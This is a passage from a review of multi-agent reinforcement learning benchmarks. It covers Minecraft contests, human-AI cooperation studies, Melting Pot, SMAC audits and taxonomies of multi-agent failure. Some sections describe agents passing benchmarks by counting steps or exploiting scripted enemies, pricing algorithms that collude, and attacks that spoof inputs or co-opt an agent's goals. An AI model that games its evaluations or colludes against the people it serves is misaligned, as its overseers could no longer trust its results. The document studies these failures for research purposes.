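The second contest, in 2018, put both of these problems to its entrants. Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition*, set out its three games:

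- In **Mob Chase**, two or more agents try to corner an animal in a pen. A capture earns 1 point, and leaving through an exit earns 0.2.
- In **Build Battle**, two teams race to build a given block structure. An agent earns 0.2 for each block it places correctly or each misplaced block it removes, and loses 0.2 for the opposite.
- In **Treasure Hunt**, each team has collectors, who can pick up treasure, and fighters, who hold off monsters in a dungeon. Every member of the winning team earns 0.25 when the collector gets the treasure and 0.5 when the collector reaches the exit, and the losing teams lose the same amounts. If anyone on a team dies, each member loses 1 point.

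Mob Chase is Pig Chase with smaller rewards. The safe choice earns 0.2 and a capture earns 1, so by the stag-hunt rule an agent should join the chase if it thinks its partner is more than 20% likely to join. Hofmann presented the game with rewards of 1 and 5, which give the same threshold.

This calculation treats a whole game as a single choice that two players make at the same time, and assumes that the capture succeeds whenever both try. In the game, agents can watch each other, change their minds, or fail to corner the animal. The threshold also rises when a capture needs more agents, to about 58% for each partner if it needs three partners who decide independently (0.58³ is about 0.2).

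Even so, 20% is far below the 75% in Skyrms's version. An agent that thinks its partner is as likely to leave as to help should still give chase. Mob Chase and Pig Chase therefore mostly test whether two agents can corner an animal together, and are less demanding tests of trust.

MARLÖ's organisers could vary the weather, the types of block, the size of the playing area, and the number and position of creatures and objects. Entrants could train on any variant, but the organisers kept the final ones secret until the deadline. In the play-offs, groups of entries met in round-robin leagues covering all three games, and the entries with the highest total scores advanced. Each agent therefore had to play with and against other teams' programs, a much tougher test with unfamiliar partners than Microsoft's two scripted types.

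Adding up the scores makes the ranking hard to interpret as a measure of cooperation. Under the published rules, six correct blocks in Build Battle earn 1.2 points, more than a capture in Mob Chase, so an agent could make up for poor teamwork in Mob Chase by building quickly in Build Battle.

Microsoft Research's *Winners announced in multi-agent reinforcement learning challenge* reports that the contest had 133 participants and that a team from Bielefeld University won. The team's agent imitated recordings of real players catching, attacking and defending. Andrew Melnik, the team's supervisor, said that the hardest part was coping with changes in the weather, the light and the appearance of objects, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in recognising the scene rather than in working with strangers. The announcement gives no scores, so it is unclear how often the winner captured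 the animal or how much its results depended on its partner. Hofmann, who led Project Malmo, said in the announcement that generalising across tasks and agents was "very hard and nowhere near solved".

### What people believe about their partner

Researchers have also used Pig Chase in psychology, to study how people treat a partner they believe to be an AI. For *Examining the Effects of Race on Human-AI Cooperation* (2021), Atkins, Brown and Dancy moved the game to a web browser and recruited 186 people in the United States, about half of them Black and half White. They told one group that the AI had learned from a predominantly Black population and a second group that it had learned from a predominantly White one. They did not mention race to the third group. In fact, everyone played with the same path-finding program, which always headed for the pig.

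Unlike the usual partner test, this experiment keeps the partner's behaviour the same and changes only the player's belief about the partner, which is what decides a stag hunt. The average final scores were as follows.

| What participants heard about the AI | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from a mostly Black population | 22.6 | 24.1 |
| It learned from a mostly White population | 12.3 | 39.1 |
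| Nothing about race | 8.9 | 62.6 |

These gaps look large, but each cell represents only about 31 people, and individual scores varied widely. Scores differed significantly between Black and White participants overall (p < 0.05). The description had no significant effect (p = 0.64), and there was no significant evidence that it affected the two groups differently (p = 0.17). The paper's summary nevertheless presents the pattern in the table as a finding.

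Dulam and Dancy (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample. They analysed data from 935 people in three groups: Black, White, and a combined group of Asian, mixed-race and other participants. Some descriptions of the AI now came with a photograph of a person. This time the effect of the description differed between groups (p < 0.01), although it was still not significant overall (p = 0.12). Black participants again scored lowest when they were told nothing about race.

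It is less clear that the descriptions changed anyone's willingness to cooperate. Under every description, participants caught the pig in 60–70% of games and left through an exit in 9–12%. Scores differed partly because some people needed more moves to catch it. The exits are poor evidence of mistrust because the researchers had told everyone to leave in the eighth game as an attention check. The analysis covered 12 games per person, so that game would account for about 8 of the 9–12 percentage points if the figures include it.

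The low threshold may explain why so few people left. If a player needs only modest confidence in the partner to justify a chase, a description can lower that confidence a lot without changing the player's decision. In a game with Skyrms's payoffs, the same drop in confidence would be more likely to change it.

Participants were all describing the same program, but their survey answers varied more than their behaviour did. Black participants tended to rate the AI as intelligent regardless of their scores. White participants were more likely to report that it worked against them when they had heard nothing about race.

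#### The cognitive model

Dulam and Dancy also built a simulated player with ACT-R, a long-established framework for modelling human memory and decisions as a set of competing rules. When several rules fit a situation, the program favours the one with the highest utility, U. After a rule leads to a reward R, its utility becomes

U + α(R − U),

where α is a learning rate, 0.2 by default. If a rule with a utility of 10 leads to a catch worth 25, its utility rises to 13.

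The simulated player decides whether to continue the chase by tracking the distance between the AI and the pig. It can also turn on the spot when it is already next to the pig. The AI moves only after the person does, so a player already in position has to use up moves while the AI comes round to the other side. Only 79 of the 935 participants turned on the spot like this. Some of the failed hunts may therefore have been coordination failures, caused by people not understanding when their partner could move rather than by a lack of trust.

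The model's average running score matched that of the combined Asian, mixed-race and other group with an R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit) under the descriptions that mentioned race. For White participants, R² ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, and for Black participants it was below 0.5. These figures are weak evidence that the model makes decisions as people do, because any player who catches pigs regularly will produce a steadily rising total. Dulam and Dancy had also adjusted a setting to bring the model's scores closer to the participants'. The model contains nothing about race, so it serves as a baseline and cannot explain why a description would affect one group more than another.

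### Agents that have to adapt to people

In the race studies, the AI responded to the person only by chasing the same pig. The cooking game Overcooked is a better test of whether a trained agent can work with people. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup they serve, but they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others alongside a program that imitated recorded human players. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with an imitation of a person, they did significantly worse than agents trained for such a partner. Trials with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The self-play agents had adapted to partners with their own efficiency and habits, which people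 didn't share. These results from small networks show that a high score with a copy is a poor guide to how an agent will do with a person, but they don't show that every form of self-play fails with people.

If an imitation of a person replaces the copy, the agent may learn to suit the imitation instead. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) addressed a harder version of the problem in *AssistanceZero*, where an AI helps a person build a house in Minecraft without knowing the plan. In this setup, which they call an assistance game, the helper shares the person's reward but has to infer the person's goal from what the person builds.

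HogRider had to decide between only two hypotheses about its partner, whereas the building helper faced more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. These were too many to list in a table, so it used a neural network to predict the person's next actions and goal, and accounted for its uncertainty when planning ahead. In a trial with people, the helper significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. This is direct evidence that it can help real partners, but only in a setting where the helper and the person share a goal.

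### Melting Pot

Contests and trials with people are expensive to repeat, and their results depend on who takes part. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) made replacing partners a standard procedure. They credit MARLÖ with bringing the tournament approach to multi-agent reinforcement learning, but use agents trained in advance in place of the other contestants.

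Each test scenario in their benchmark combines a "substrate", which is a game with its map and rules, and a "background population", which is a set of agents that the developers have already trained in that game. Researchers may train a "focal population" in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background agents, and the focal agents cannot learn during the test. The first release had more than 80 scenarios, in games for two to 16 players.

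A test runs as follows.

1. The program fills some places in the game with policies drawn at random from the focal population.
2. It fills the remaining places from the background population.
3. Everyone plays, and each player receives its own reward.
4. The score is the average total reward of the focal players.

As a formula, with m focal players, the score is

(1/m) × Σ cᵢ × E[Rᵢ],

where cᵢ is 1 if player i is focal and 0 if it is not, Rᵢ is that player's total reward, and E is the average over many random draws of players and games.

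Leibo and colleagues distinguish the tests by who is in the majority. In "resident" mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether their way of cooperating still works with a few strangers present. In "visitor" mode, the focal agents are the minority and may have to learn the others' habits by watching them. A third mode has no strangers and fills every place with copies of one focal policy, to see what happens when everyone follows it.

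Drawing the players at random also rules out a fixed division of labour. Suppose agents have trained in teams of two in which one always cleans a river and the other always picks apples. A random draw may pair two cleaners or two pickers. To do well, each agent must be able to do either job and notice which one its partner isn't doing.

#### Mixed motives

Many of the games are harder than Pig Chase in another way, because an agent can gain at its partners' expense. One is Clean Up, the river-and-apples game from the PettingZoo study. Another is Commons Harvest, in which apples stop growing back if the players strip a patch bare. Each player benefits from eating now, but everyone benefits if all hold back. In one version, two players are needed to defend a room full of apples, and they must also agree not to pick too many.

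Leibo and colleagues found that training agents to maximise the group's total reward often made them less robust with strangers than training them to maximise their own, possibly because agents whose teammates always shared their reward had never had to deal with anyone who took advantage. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that counting a partner's reward as one's own helped pairs cooperate in a stag hunt, but this may be a weakness when a new partner doesn't do the same.

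The main score can also hide harm to the background players. If five focal players earn 10 points each and three background players earn 2 each, the score is 10, even if the background players earned 8 each before the focal players arrived. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the background players' rewards separately, as a sign of how trained agents might affect people around them.

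#### Changing the partners and the task together

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) change the task, the teammates and the opponents together in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*. They argue that earlier research changed too little at a time. Some studies moved a whole trained team to a new task, while others gave one agent new partners in a familiar task, a problem called ad hoc teamwork.

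Wang and colleagues' agent keeps a memory of how various teammates and opponents have behaved. When it meets new ones, it retrieves similar behaviour from this memory, and a second network uses that behaviour to adjust the weights of the agent's policy. This agent can therefore produce a new policy for each situation, whereas HogRider switched between two ready-made ones. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods on SMAC, Overcooked and Melting Pot. The partners in their tests were artificial, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would work with people.

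### What a change of partner can measure

Suppose two pairs of warehouse robots have each learned to pass in a narrow corridor. Both robots in one pair keep left, both in the other keep right, and each pair makes ten deliveries an hour. If the pairs then exchange a member, the robots meet head-on and deliver nothing, which could not have been predicted from the pairs' identical scores.

An agent's score can also drop after a change of partner simply because the new partner is weak. In Pig Chase, no player does well with a Random agent, which contributes little to the hunt, so a low score with that partner doesn't prove that an agent failed to adapt. A fair test compares the agent with one that trained with the same partner from the start. The difference between their scores shows how much was lost through unfamiliarity. Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, described earlier, allows a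 rough version of this comparison.

The choice of test partners matters just as much. With Microsoft's mixture, an agent's average score is 0.75 times its score with Focused partners plus 0.25 times its score with Random ones. An agent that averages 20 points with Focused partners and none with Random ones gets 15 overall, and so beats an agent that earns 14 with both, even though the second agent copes better with a change of partner. Reporting separate scores for each partner avoids this problem.

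HogRider's method has a further weakness when the list of types is short. It assumes that every partner is either Random or Focused, so it has to interpret any new kind of partner as one of the two. For example, a partner that heads straight for the exit would often move away from the pig, so HogRider would probably come to treat it as Random and might wait for the pig to wander. Meanwhile the partner would leave, collect 5 points and end the game. More accurate updating would not help, because neither type describes this partner.

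Melting Pot has a much longer list, but its developers still chose the games and trained the background agents. It also leaves out communication through language, so an agent can do well in all its scenarios without ever meeting a partner that makes a promise, asks a question or misunderstands an instruction.

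## Audits of what the benchmark scores measure

Melting Pot tests agents by changing their partners, while other researchers have tested the tasks themselves by checking whether a team can score well without the skills a task is supposed to require. The best-known case is SMAC, a set of StarCraft II battles that largely replaced TorchCraft. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and seven colleagues reported in *SMACv2* that teams could win many of these battles while seeing almost nothing of the battlefield.

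### Winning without looking

Ellis and colleagues trained two versions of each team. The ordinary version received SMAC's usual observations and the current time step. The "open-loop" version received only the time step and each agent's ID, so it could learn what to do at step 12 but not how to respond when an enemy came closer. They trained both versions three times with MAPPO, and also tried QMIX on maps that the open-loop MAPPO team could not completely solve.

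| How the open-loop teams did | Battles |
|---|---|
| As well as ordinary MAPPO teams | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots each; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each; the same with a Colossus added to each side; Zerglings and Banelings on both sides |
| Much worse than ordinary MAPPO teams, but still with high win rates | 8 Marines against 9; 27 Marines against 30 |
| Well with QMIX, although MAPPO learned nothing | 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings |
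| No good policy with either method | 5 Marines against 6; 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots; 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings in a corridor; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots |

The open-loop teams still had some information about which enemies were close. Both versions also received SMAC's list of available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is in range.

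In a second test, the researchers used a new network to predict trained QMIX teams' estimates of future reward, with every feature of the battle hidden from it. For most of an episode, its error was only 5–10% of the average estimate. This is weaker evidence than the win rates because future reward tends to fall as a battle goes on. The time step therefore predicts much of it, even if the choice between two actions depends on what the agent observes.

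### How a memorised sequence can pass for teamwork

Suppose two soldiers guard a gate. One enemy arrives from the left at step 4 and another from the right at step 6. An enemy dies only if both soldiers shoot it on the step when it arrives, and the team loses if either enemy survives. The team wins every time if each soldier waits three steps, shoots left, waits one step, and shoots right. Each soldier is only counting steps, even though an observer would see both hold their fire, pick the same target and switch together to the next.

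If a coin toss before each episode decides which side the first enemy comes from, the same list wins half the time. If the first enemy is also equally likely to arrive at step 4, 5 or 6, with the second always two steps behind, the list wins only one battle in six. Soldiers who look for enemies and shoot whichever has just arrived still win every time.

The list also depends on a predictable enemy. If the second attacker held back after the first one died, the list would fail even from a fixed start. SMAC's enemy seems to be much simpler than that. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) rebuilt SMAC without StarCraft II. Its enemy relies on a single order to march to a given place, attack any unit on the way, and guard the place on arrival. Learning methods earned similar returns in this copy and in SMAC, and ranked in the same order.

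Random starts force the soldiers to look at the enemy, but not at each other. Both see the same attacker, so each can shoot it without considering what the other will do. The task would be harder if only one soldier could see the attacker and the other had to infer its position from the first's behaviour. Ellis and colleagues call this "meaningful partial observability", which requires one agent to know something that matters to another's choice and that the other cannot work out from its own observations.

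### Random starts and hidden enemies

Three of the eight people who wrote *SMACv2* had also helped to create SMAC, so the criticism came partly from the benchmark's own designers. Their reply was a new version with three changes:

- The armies vary. Each episode draws units from three types, with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%.
- The starting positions vary. Either the two sides mirror each other across the map, or the enemy surrounds the team.
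- Units have different ranges. Each type has its own sight and attack range from the game, instead of the same distances for all.

The open-loop team could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Ordinary teams trained with QMIX and MAPPO had come close to perfect scores on most of SMAC, but in the 2022 tests on SMACv2 they won only about half their battles when the armies were equal. They won very few when the enemy had more units, especially with 20 units against 23.

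Ellis and colleagues tested the effect of each change by undoing the changes one at a time in five-against-five battles. Without random starts, MAPPO again won almost every battle. The variety of units also made a large difference, but the new ranges made only a small one. Teams without memory did worse but still learned reasonable policies. The main difficulty was therefore coping with many different battles, rather than working out what teammates could see. The enemy was still controlled by a script that chased the agents, and they learned to exploit this by luring it out of position.

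The researchers added a separate test of hidden information, in which six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. A random draw gives each other agent a probability p of being able to see that enemy too. The agents cannot send messages, so whoever spots an enemy has to guide the others through its own behaviour. Teams came close to solving the task in several cases when p was 1, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates when p was 0 and did little better when it was 0.5.

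This test worked only after the researchers removed the list of available actions. With the list in place, hiding enemies made little difference, which suggests that the list had also helped the open-loop teams in SMAC. The low scores at p = 0 show that losing sight of enemies hurts a team, but not how much the team could recover by signalling well, because nobody has established the best possible score under those conditions.

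### How certain is a 90% win rate?

Even on a well-designed task, a difference between two scores may be due to chance. If a team wins a proportion p of n independent test episodes, the standard error of its win rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a 90% win rate over 32 episodes, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/32) = 0.053, or about 5 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, which allows for the ceiling at 100%, runs from about 75% to 96%. If another team wins 80% of 32 episodes, the ten-point gap has a standard error of nearly nine points, so it could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the 90% figure to one point would take 900 episodes.

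More test episodes cannot make up for too few training runs, because the same method may produce a good team in one run and a poor one in the next. Suppose a method's true win rate averages 90% across runs, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With five runs and 32 test episodes for each, the average has a standard error of 5.0 points. Unlimited test episodes would reduce it only to 4.5, whereas doubling the number of runs would reduce it to 3.5.

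Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined the evaluation methods in 75 papers accepted for publication between 2016 and 2022. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. The number of training runs was not standardised, and most papers used few. Many also left out how often agents were tested or how many test episodes were used.

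Scores for the same method also differed between papers. Reported win rates for QMIX, the most popular method in the collection, varied widely on several SMAC maps. On one map, the benchmark version and training length explained part of the difference, but win rates still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported. A new method can therefore appear to beat QMIX because its developers ran a weak version of QMIX.

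The choice of maps can also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which covered four methods on 14 maps with five runs each. Across all 14 maps, QMIX beat the simpler VDN. On a selection of six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the two methods performed equally well at the end of training, and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has many chances to find a set that favours a particular method.

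*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, covered 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. QMIX scores still varied widely, except on easy maps. The proportion of papers reporting the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. Measures of spread were probably missing from 33.8% of the older papers and 31% of the newer ones. The review describes these figures as the proportion of papers that report spread, but the first matches the third that Gorsane and colleagues found without any measure of uncertainty.

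Singh and colleagues also found that fewer researchers were comparing their methods with independent learners. This matters for claims about cooperation because, without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether training the team centrally helped.

Gorsane and colleagues recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. They also wanted the designers of each benchmark to choose a fixed set of maps for everyone to use. Ellis and colleagues agreed that researchers should not rely on any single benchmark, including their own.

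### Do the tasks need memory or teammates?

The open-loop test shows whether a team needs its observations. In their 2026 audit of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues also tried to measure whether it needs memory and whether its members respond to one another. They trained teams with IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, ten times each. The agents did not share weights. They then applied four tests:

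1. Did memory significantly improve the score, and did the agents use it?
2. Did one agent's history help to predict another's action, beyond what the second agent's own history and current observation revealed?
3. Were the agents' actions on the same step related, beyond what their current observations explained?
4. Did one agent's past help to predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past revealed?

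The table shows how many scenarios passed each test. MaBrax splits the control of a simulated robot's joints among several agents. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

| Tasks | Memory helped | Teammate's history informative | Actions linked on the same step | Past actions linked to later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environment | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
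| SMAX, SMAC-style maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, revised | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **16 of 37 (43%)** | **26 of 37 (70%)** | **24 of 37 (65%)** | **30 of 37 (81%)** |

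The memory results are the easiest to interpret, though they depend on the learning methods as well as the tasks. In Hanabi, the agents may have failed to learn to use memory. The researchers' 2025 version of the game also showed players the whole discard pile, which left them less to remember. A benefit from memory does not prove that agents were working out what they couldn't see, because memory also lets them count steps. The open-loop results show how well agents can perform in SMAC by counting alone.

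The second test is harder to trust. As a formula, it measures

H(aⱼ | τⱼ) − H(aⱼ | τⱼ, τᵢ),

where aⱼ is agent j's action, τᵢ and τⱼ are the two agents' histories including their current observations, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the action. But in a decentralised team, agent j chooses its action from its own history alone. Once that history is known, agent i's history can add nothing, so the exact value should be zero. Positive values probably come from the approximations needed to estimate it. The measure did rise in the revised Overcooked, whose designers deliberately hid information from each cook, so it may still respond to something real about a task. Even so, the 70% figure is weak evidence that agents relied on their teammates' private information.

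The fourth test avoids this problem because it leaves out what agent j currently sees. If a teammate's last move changes that view, the teammate's past can help predict what j does next. This link was stronger in the particle environment's speaker and listener task than in the other two particle tasks, which makes sense because the listener learns the goal only from the speaker's symbols.

Tessera and colleagues also question whether SMACv2 made hidden information more important, since two thirds of the scenarios in each style of SMAX map passed the second test. This comparison is weak evidence because the newer style had only three maps and SMAX only imitates the StarCraft battles. Ellis and colleagues had already concluded that hidden information was not the main difficulty in SMACv2. They had designed their separate test with hidden enemies to make hidden information important, and the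 audit did not include that test.

For the last three tests, a scenario passed if any agent, under any of the training methods, scored above the average for shuffled data. A scenario could easily pass by chance, so failures are more informative than passes. The tests also measure only statistical links, so they cannot show that one agent's behaviour caused another's.

Some tasks require even less than a memoryless policy. Tessera and colleagues (2025) found that agents in some MaBrax tasks made progress with no observations at all, not even the time step. The POBAX library, from *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), avoids such tasks by including only those in which dealing better with hidden information improves the score. But POBAX is a general reinforcement-learning benchmark, so a good score on it is not evidence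 of teamwork.

### Less predictable enemies

SMACv2 kept SMAC's scripted enemy, but several groups have replaced it. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) changed SMAC so that two teams could train against each other, with either three Marines or three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, 2024) added a mixture of enemy scripts and an interface for self-play, and reported that learned policies transferred poorly to enemies they had not trained against. *MARPO* (2025) tests its learning method on both SMAC and SMAC-Hard because SMAC's limited range of enemies often leads to overfitting.

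*StarCraft+* (2025) uses trained teams as the enemy. In one mode, two teams learn against each other. In another, the learning team faces trained opponents that vary between episodes, and this variety improved its performance. But a small difference in army size still affected results, as it had in SMACv2. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-Hard with enemy teams trained using VDN, QMIX and QTRAN.

Most of these trained enemies stop learning before the test, so they are more varied than a script but no more able to adapt. When both sides keep learning, the win rate is harder to interpret, because two equally good teams with equal armies will each win about half their battles, whether both are excellent or both are poor. Researchers still need some fixed opponents for comparison. Playing against a new enemy also does not test how an agent would work with a new teammate.

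Even so, the scripted enemy was still in use in 2026, for example in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### TorchCraft, Gym-style tasks and Minecraft

The TorchCraft battles also had set armies and a scripted enemy, so a memorised sequence of orders might have won some of them. Nobody appears to have tested this with an open-loop team. Memorisation is unlikely to be the full explanation, however. For example, Carion and colleagues' controller won battles with four times as many Wraiths as it had trained with, which it could not have done by replaying a list of orders. The statistical criticisms do apply, because BiCNet's leads over 100 games were narrow.

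The Gym-style tasks differ more from one another. Particle tasks usually vary the positions or the goal between episodes, so a fixed list of moves won't work, and all three that Tessera and colleagues tested passed every part of their audit. In most versions of level-based foraging, each agent sees the whole grid, so those versions cannot test whether agents cope with hidden information. Small numbers of training runs are a problem here too, as in Lowe and colleagues' experiments.

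A memorised sequence of actions would have been of little use in the Minecraft contests, because Pig Chase's pig wandered and the partner's type changed between games, and MARLÖ's organisers kept the final versions of its tasks secret. Chance could still have affected the rankings. If the variances reported for HogRider and the runner-up describe differences between games, each agent would have to play about 210 games before HogRider's lead exceeded the usual 95% margin of error.

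Overfitting to a familiar opponent can also happen in Minecraft. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested a team controlled by language models against built-in opponents in two contests, as the team practised against a copy of itself. In one contest, its average result fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 practice episodes. In the other, where opponents had little effect on each other's objectives, it improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15. Each test used only one episode per opponent, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop in the first contest fits the researchers' explanation that the team had specialised against itself.

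## Theories of multi-agent failure and tests that search for it

The audits above test whether a task requires cooperation. Other researchers study failure, either by classifying the ways a group of agents can go wrong or by searching for situations that trained agents handle badly.

### Manheim's five failure modes

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the difference between a goal and a metric, the number that an agent maximises in its place. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn may reward teachers for exam results, and the two come apart once teachers drill pupils for the exam. A single agent can cause this kind of failure. Manheim is concerned with failures that take at least two, in which an agent that could have done well harms its own outcome because of what others do. He lists five:

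- **Accidental steering:** several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
- **Coordination failure:** agents clash although their goals are compatible. Scientists may all want knowledge to advance, but they compete for a fixed pool of grants, and the effort they put into applications is lost to research.
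- **Adversarial optimisation:** an opponent learns how a victim makes decisions and steers it towards the cases it handles worst, as when a chess program chooses the openings that its opponent plays badly.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent gives the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence from it.
- **Goal co-option:** an opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and changes the victim's reward, data or output directly.

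In Manheim's model of the grant problem, agents split a fixed resource in proportion to what each spends on claiming it. Suppose two agents have 10 units of money each. If both spend 1 on their claims, each gets half the resource and has 9 left to make use of it. If both spend 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left.

Manheim describes the list as conceptually complete, although his examples mostly involve two parties. He argues that such failures are unavoidable in complex systems because every agent relies on a simplified model of the world and of the other agents. This is a good reason to expect some failures, but it doesn't show how often they will happen or how much harm they will do. In 2018, he judged the failures seen up to then to be "minimally disruptive".

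### Four agents and one limit

One of Manheim's models of accidental steering shows how agents can all improve their own numbers and still ruin a goal they share. Each agent i controls a variable xᵢ, which is also its metric. If X is the total of these variables, the shared goal is

- G = a + X, if X is at most T;
- G = a − X, if X is greater than T,

where T is a limit and a is a constant. Suppose there are four agents, each variable starts at 2, the limit is 10 and a is zero. Each agent then raises its variable from 2 to 3.

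| Agents that have raised their variable | Total | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| One | 9 | 9 |
| Two | 10 | 10 |
| Three | 11 | −11 |
| Four | 12 | −12 |

Every agent's metric has risen by half, while the score on the shared goal has fallen from 8 to −12. No agent could have caused this alone, and the first two increases helped everyone. Manheim compares this failure to overfishing, where each group sees only its own waters and the fish population collapses once the total catch is too large.

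Agents that know the limit and the current total can still exceed it if they act simultaneously. Each one sees a total of 8, calculates that its own increase will make it 9, and goes ahead. If they take turns and see the new total each time, the third agent can stop at 10. The order of moves can therefore determine whether the failure happens, and Malmo and PettingZoo let an experimenter control that order. A fixed allowance of 2.5 per agent would also prevent this without any communication, but somebody has to know the limit to set it. Manheim notes that people often fail to identify such limits until a system breaks.

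Rewarding the agents for the shared goal instead of their own metrics would help, but they would still have a credit-assignment problem. If the total were 12, one agent returning to 2 would raise the goal only from −12 to −11, while two agents doing so together would raise it to 10.

Manheim's categories overlap here. He lists this model under accidental steering, but calls the overfishing example a type of coordination failure.

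### Sorting failures by what the agents want

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The 44 authors include Jakob Foerster, who worked on COMA, and Joel Leibo, who worked on Melting Pot. Their scheme has three failure modes:

- **Miscoordination:** agents have the same goal but choose actions that do not fit together.
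- **Conflict:** agents have different but overlapping goals, and end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

Under this scheme, overfishing is miscoordination if all the crews share the income from the total catch, and conflict if each crew keeps the income from its own catch. Manheim would call both accidental steering, because the mechanism is the same. Better communication may be enough to solve miscoordination, but conflict may also require a change in incentives. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable.

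Hammond and colleagues also discuss collusion, which is not one of Manheim's five modes. Their example is German petrol stations, which began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. This can happen without the programs exchanging messages, since each may learn that keeping prices high is profitable.

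An attack by an outsider does not fit neatly into any of the three modes. Hammond and colleagues discuss such attacks under "multi-agent security", one of their seven risk factors for failure. They call Manheim's paper the work most similar to their own, but argue that excessive optimisation of a metric cannot explain every risk factor.

They also ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The American rules require drivers to pull over to the right for an approaching emergency vehicle, while the Indian rules require them to pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with two of 40 (5%) for models without this training. The result shows that making each agent better at following its own local rules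 can make a pair of agents perform worse together. It does not indicate how often agents will learn conflicting conventions, because the experimenters built the incompatibility in.

### Which failures the three platforms could produce

The table applies both schemes to the 2016 platforms. "As supplied" means a researcher only needs to add learning agents to the platform's own settings and tasks. "With work" means the researcher also has to write a new task or extra code. The entries are based on how the software works, not on experiments.

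| Failure | Malmo | OpenAI Gym | TorchCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidental steering** | With work: agents share a world, but the task needs a joint limit | With work: the interface has room for only one agent | With work: the experimenter has to define the agents, their metrics and the limit |
| **Coordination failure (miscoordination)** | As supplied: catching an animal in the open takes several agents, and they can share the reward | With work: the single agent has no teammate | With work: a single controller has nobody to clash with, so the experimenter has to divide the army |
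| **Conflict** | As supplied: each agent can have its own reward | With work: it needs a second agent with its own reward | With work: units compete for targets if each is rewarded for its own damage |
| **Collusion** | With work: agents can chat, but they need a contest in which secret cooperation pays | With work: it needs at least two competing agents | With work: it needs competing players that gain by not fighting |
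| **Adversarial optimisation** | As supplied: a mission can give agents opposed rewards | As supplied in the first release: a learner could exploit Pachi, the built-in Go player | With work: the enemy script has habits to exploit, but the experimenter has to define a reward |
| **Input spoofing and filtering** | As supplied: agents can send false chat messages | With work: extra code has to alter what the agent observes | Filtering as supplied, because enemies can stay out of sight; spoofing needs code that alters the frame |
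| **Goal co-option** | Not at all: ordinary game commands cannot change another agent's reward or program | Not at all: the agent can only pass an action to the environment | Not at all: orders go to the game, not to the program that runs the units |

The last row concerns what agents can do by playing. Researchers can imitate goal co-option by changing an agent's reward themselves, and a bug in a game might let an agent carry it out. But these platforms were poor places to look for it, because agents in them normally can't access the underlying computer system.

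### An opponent that wins by lying down

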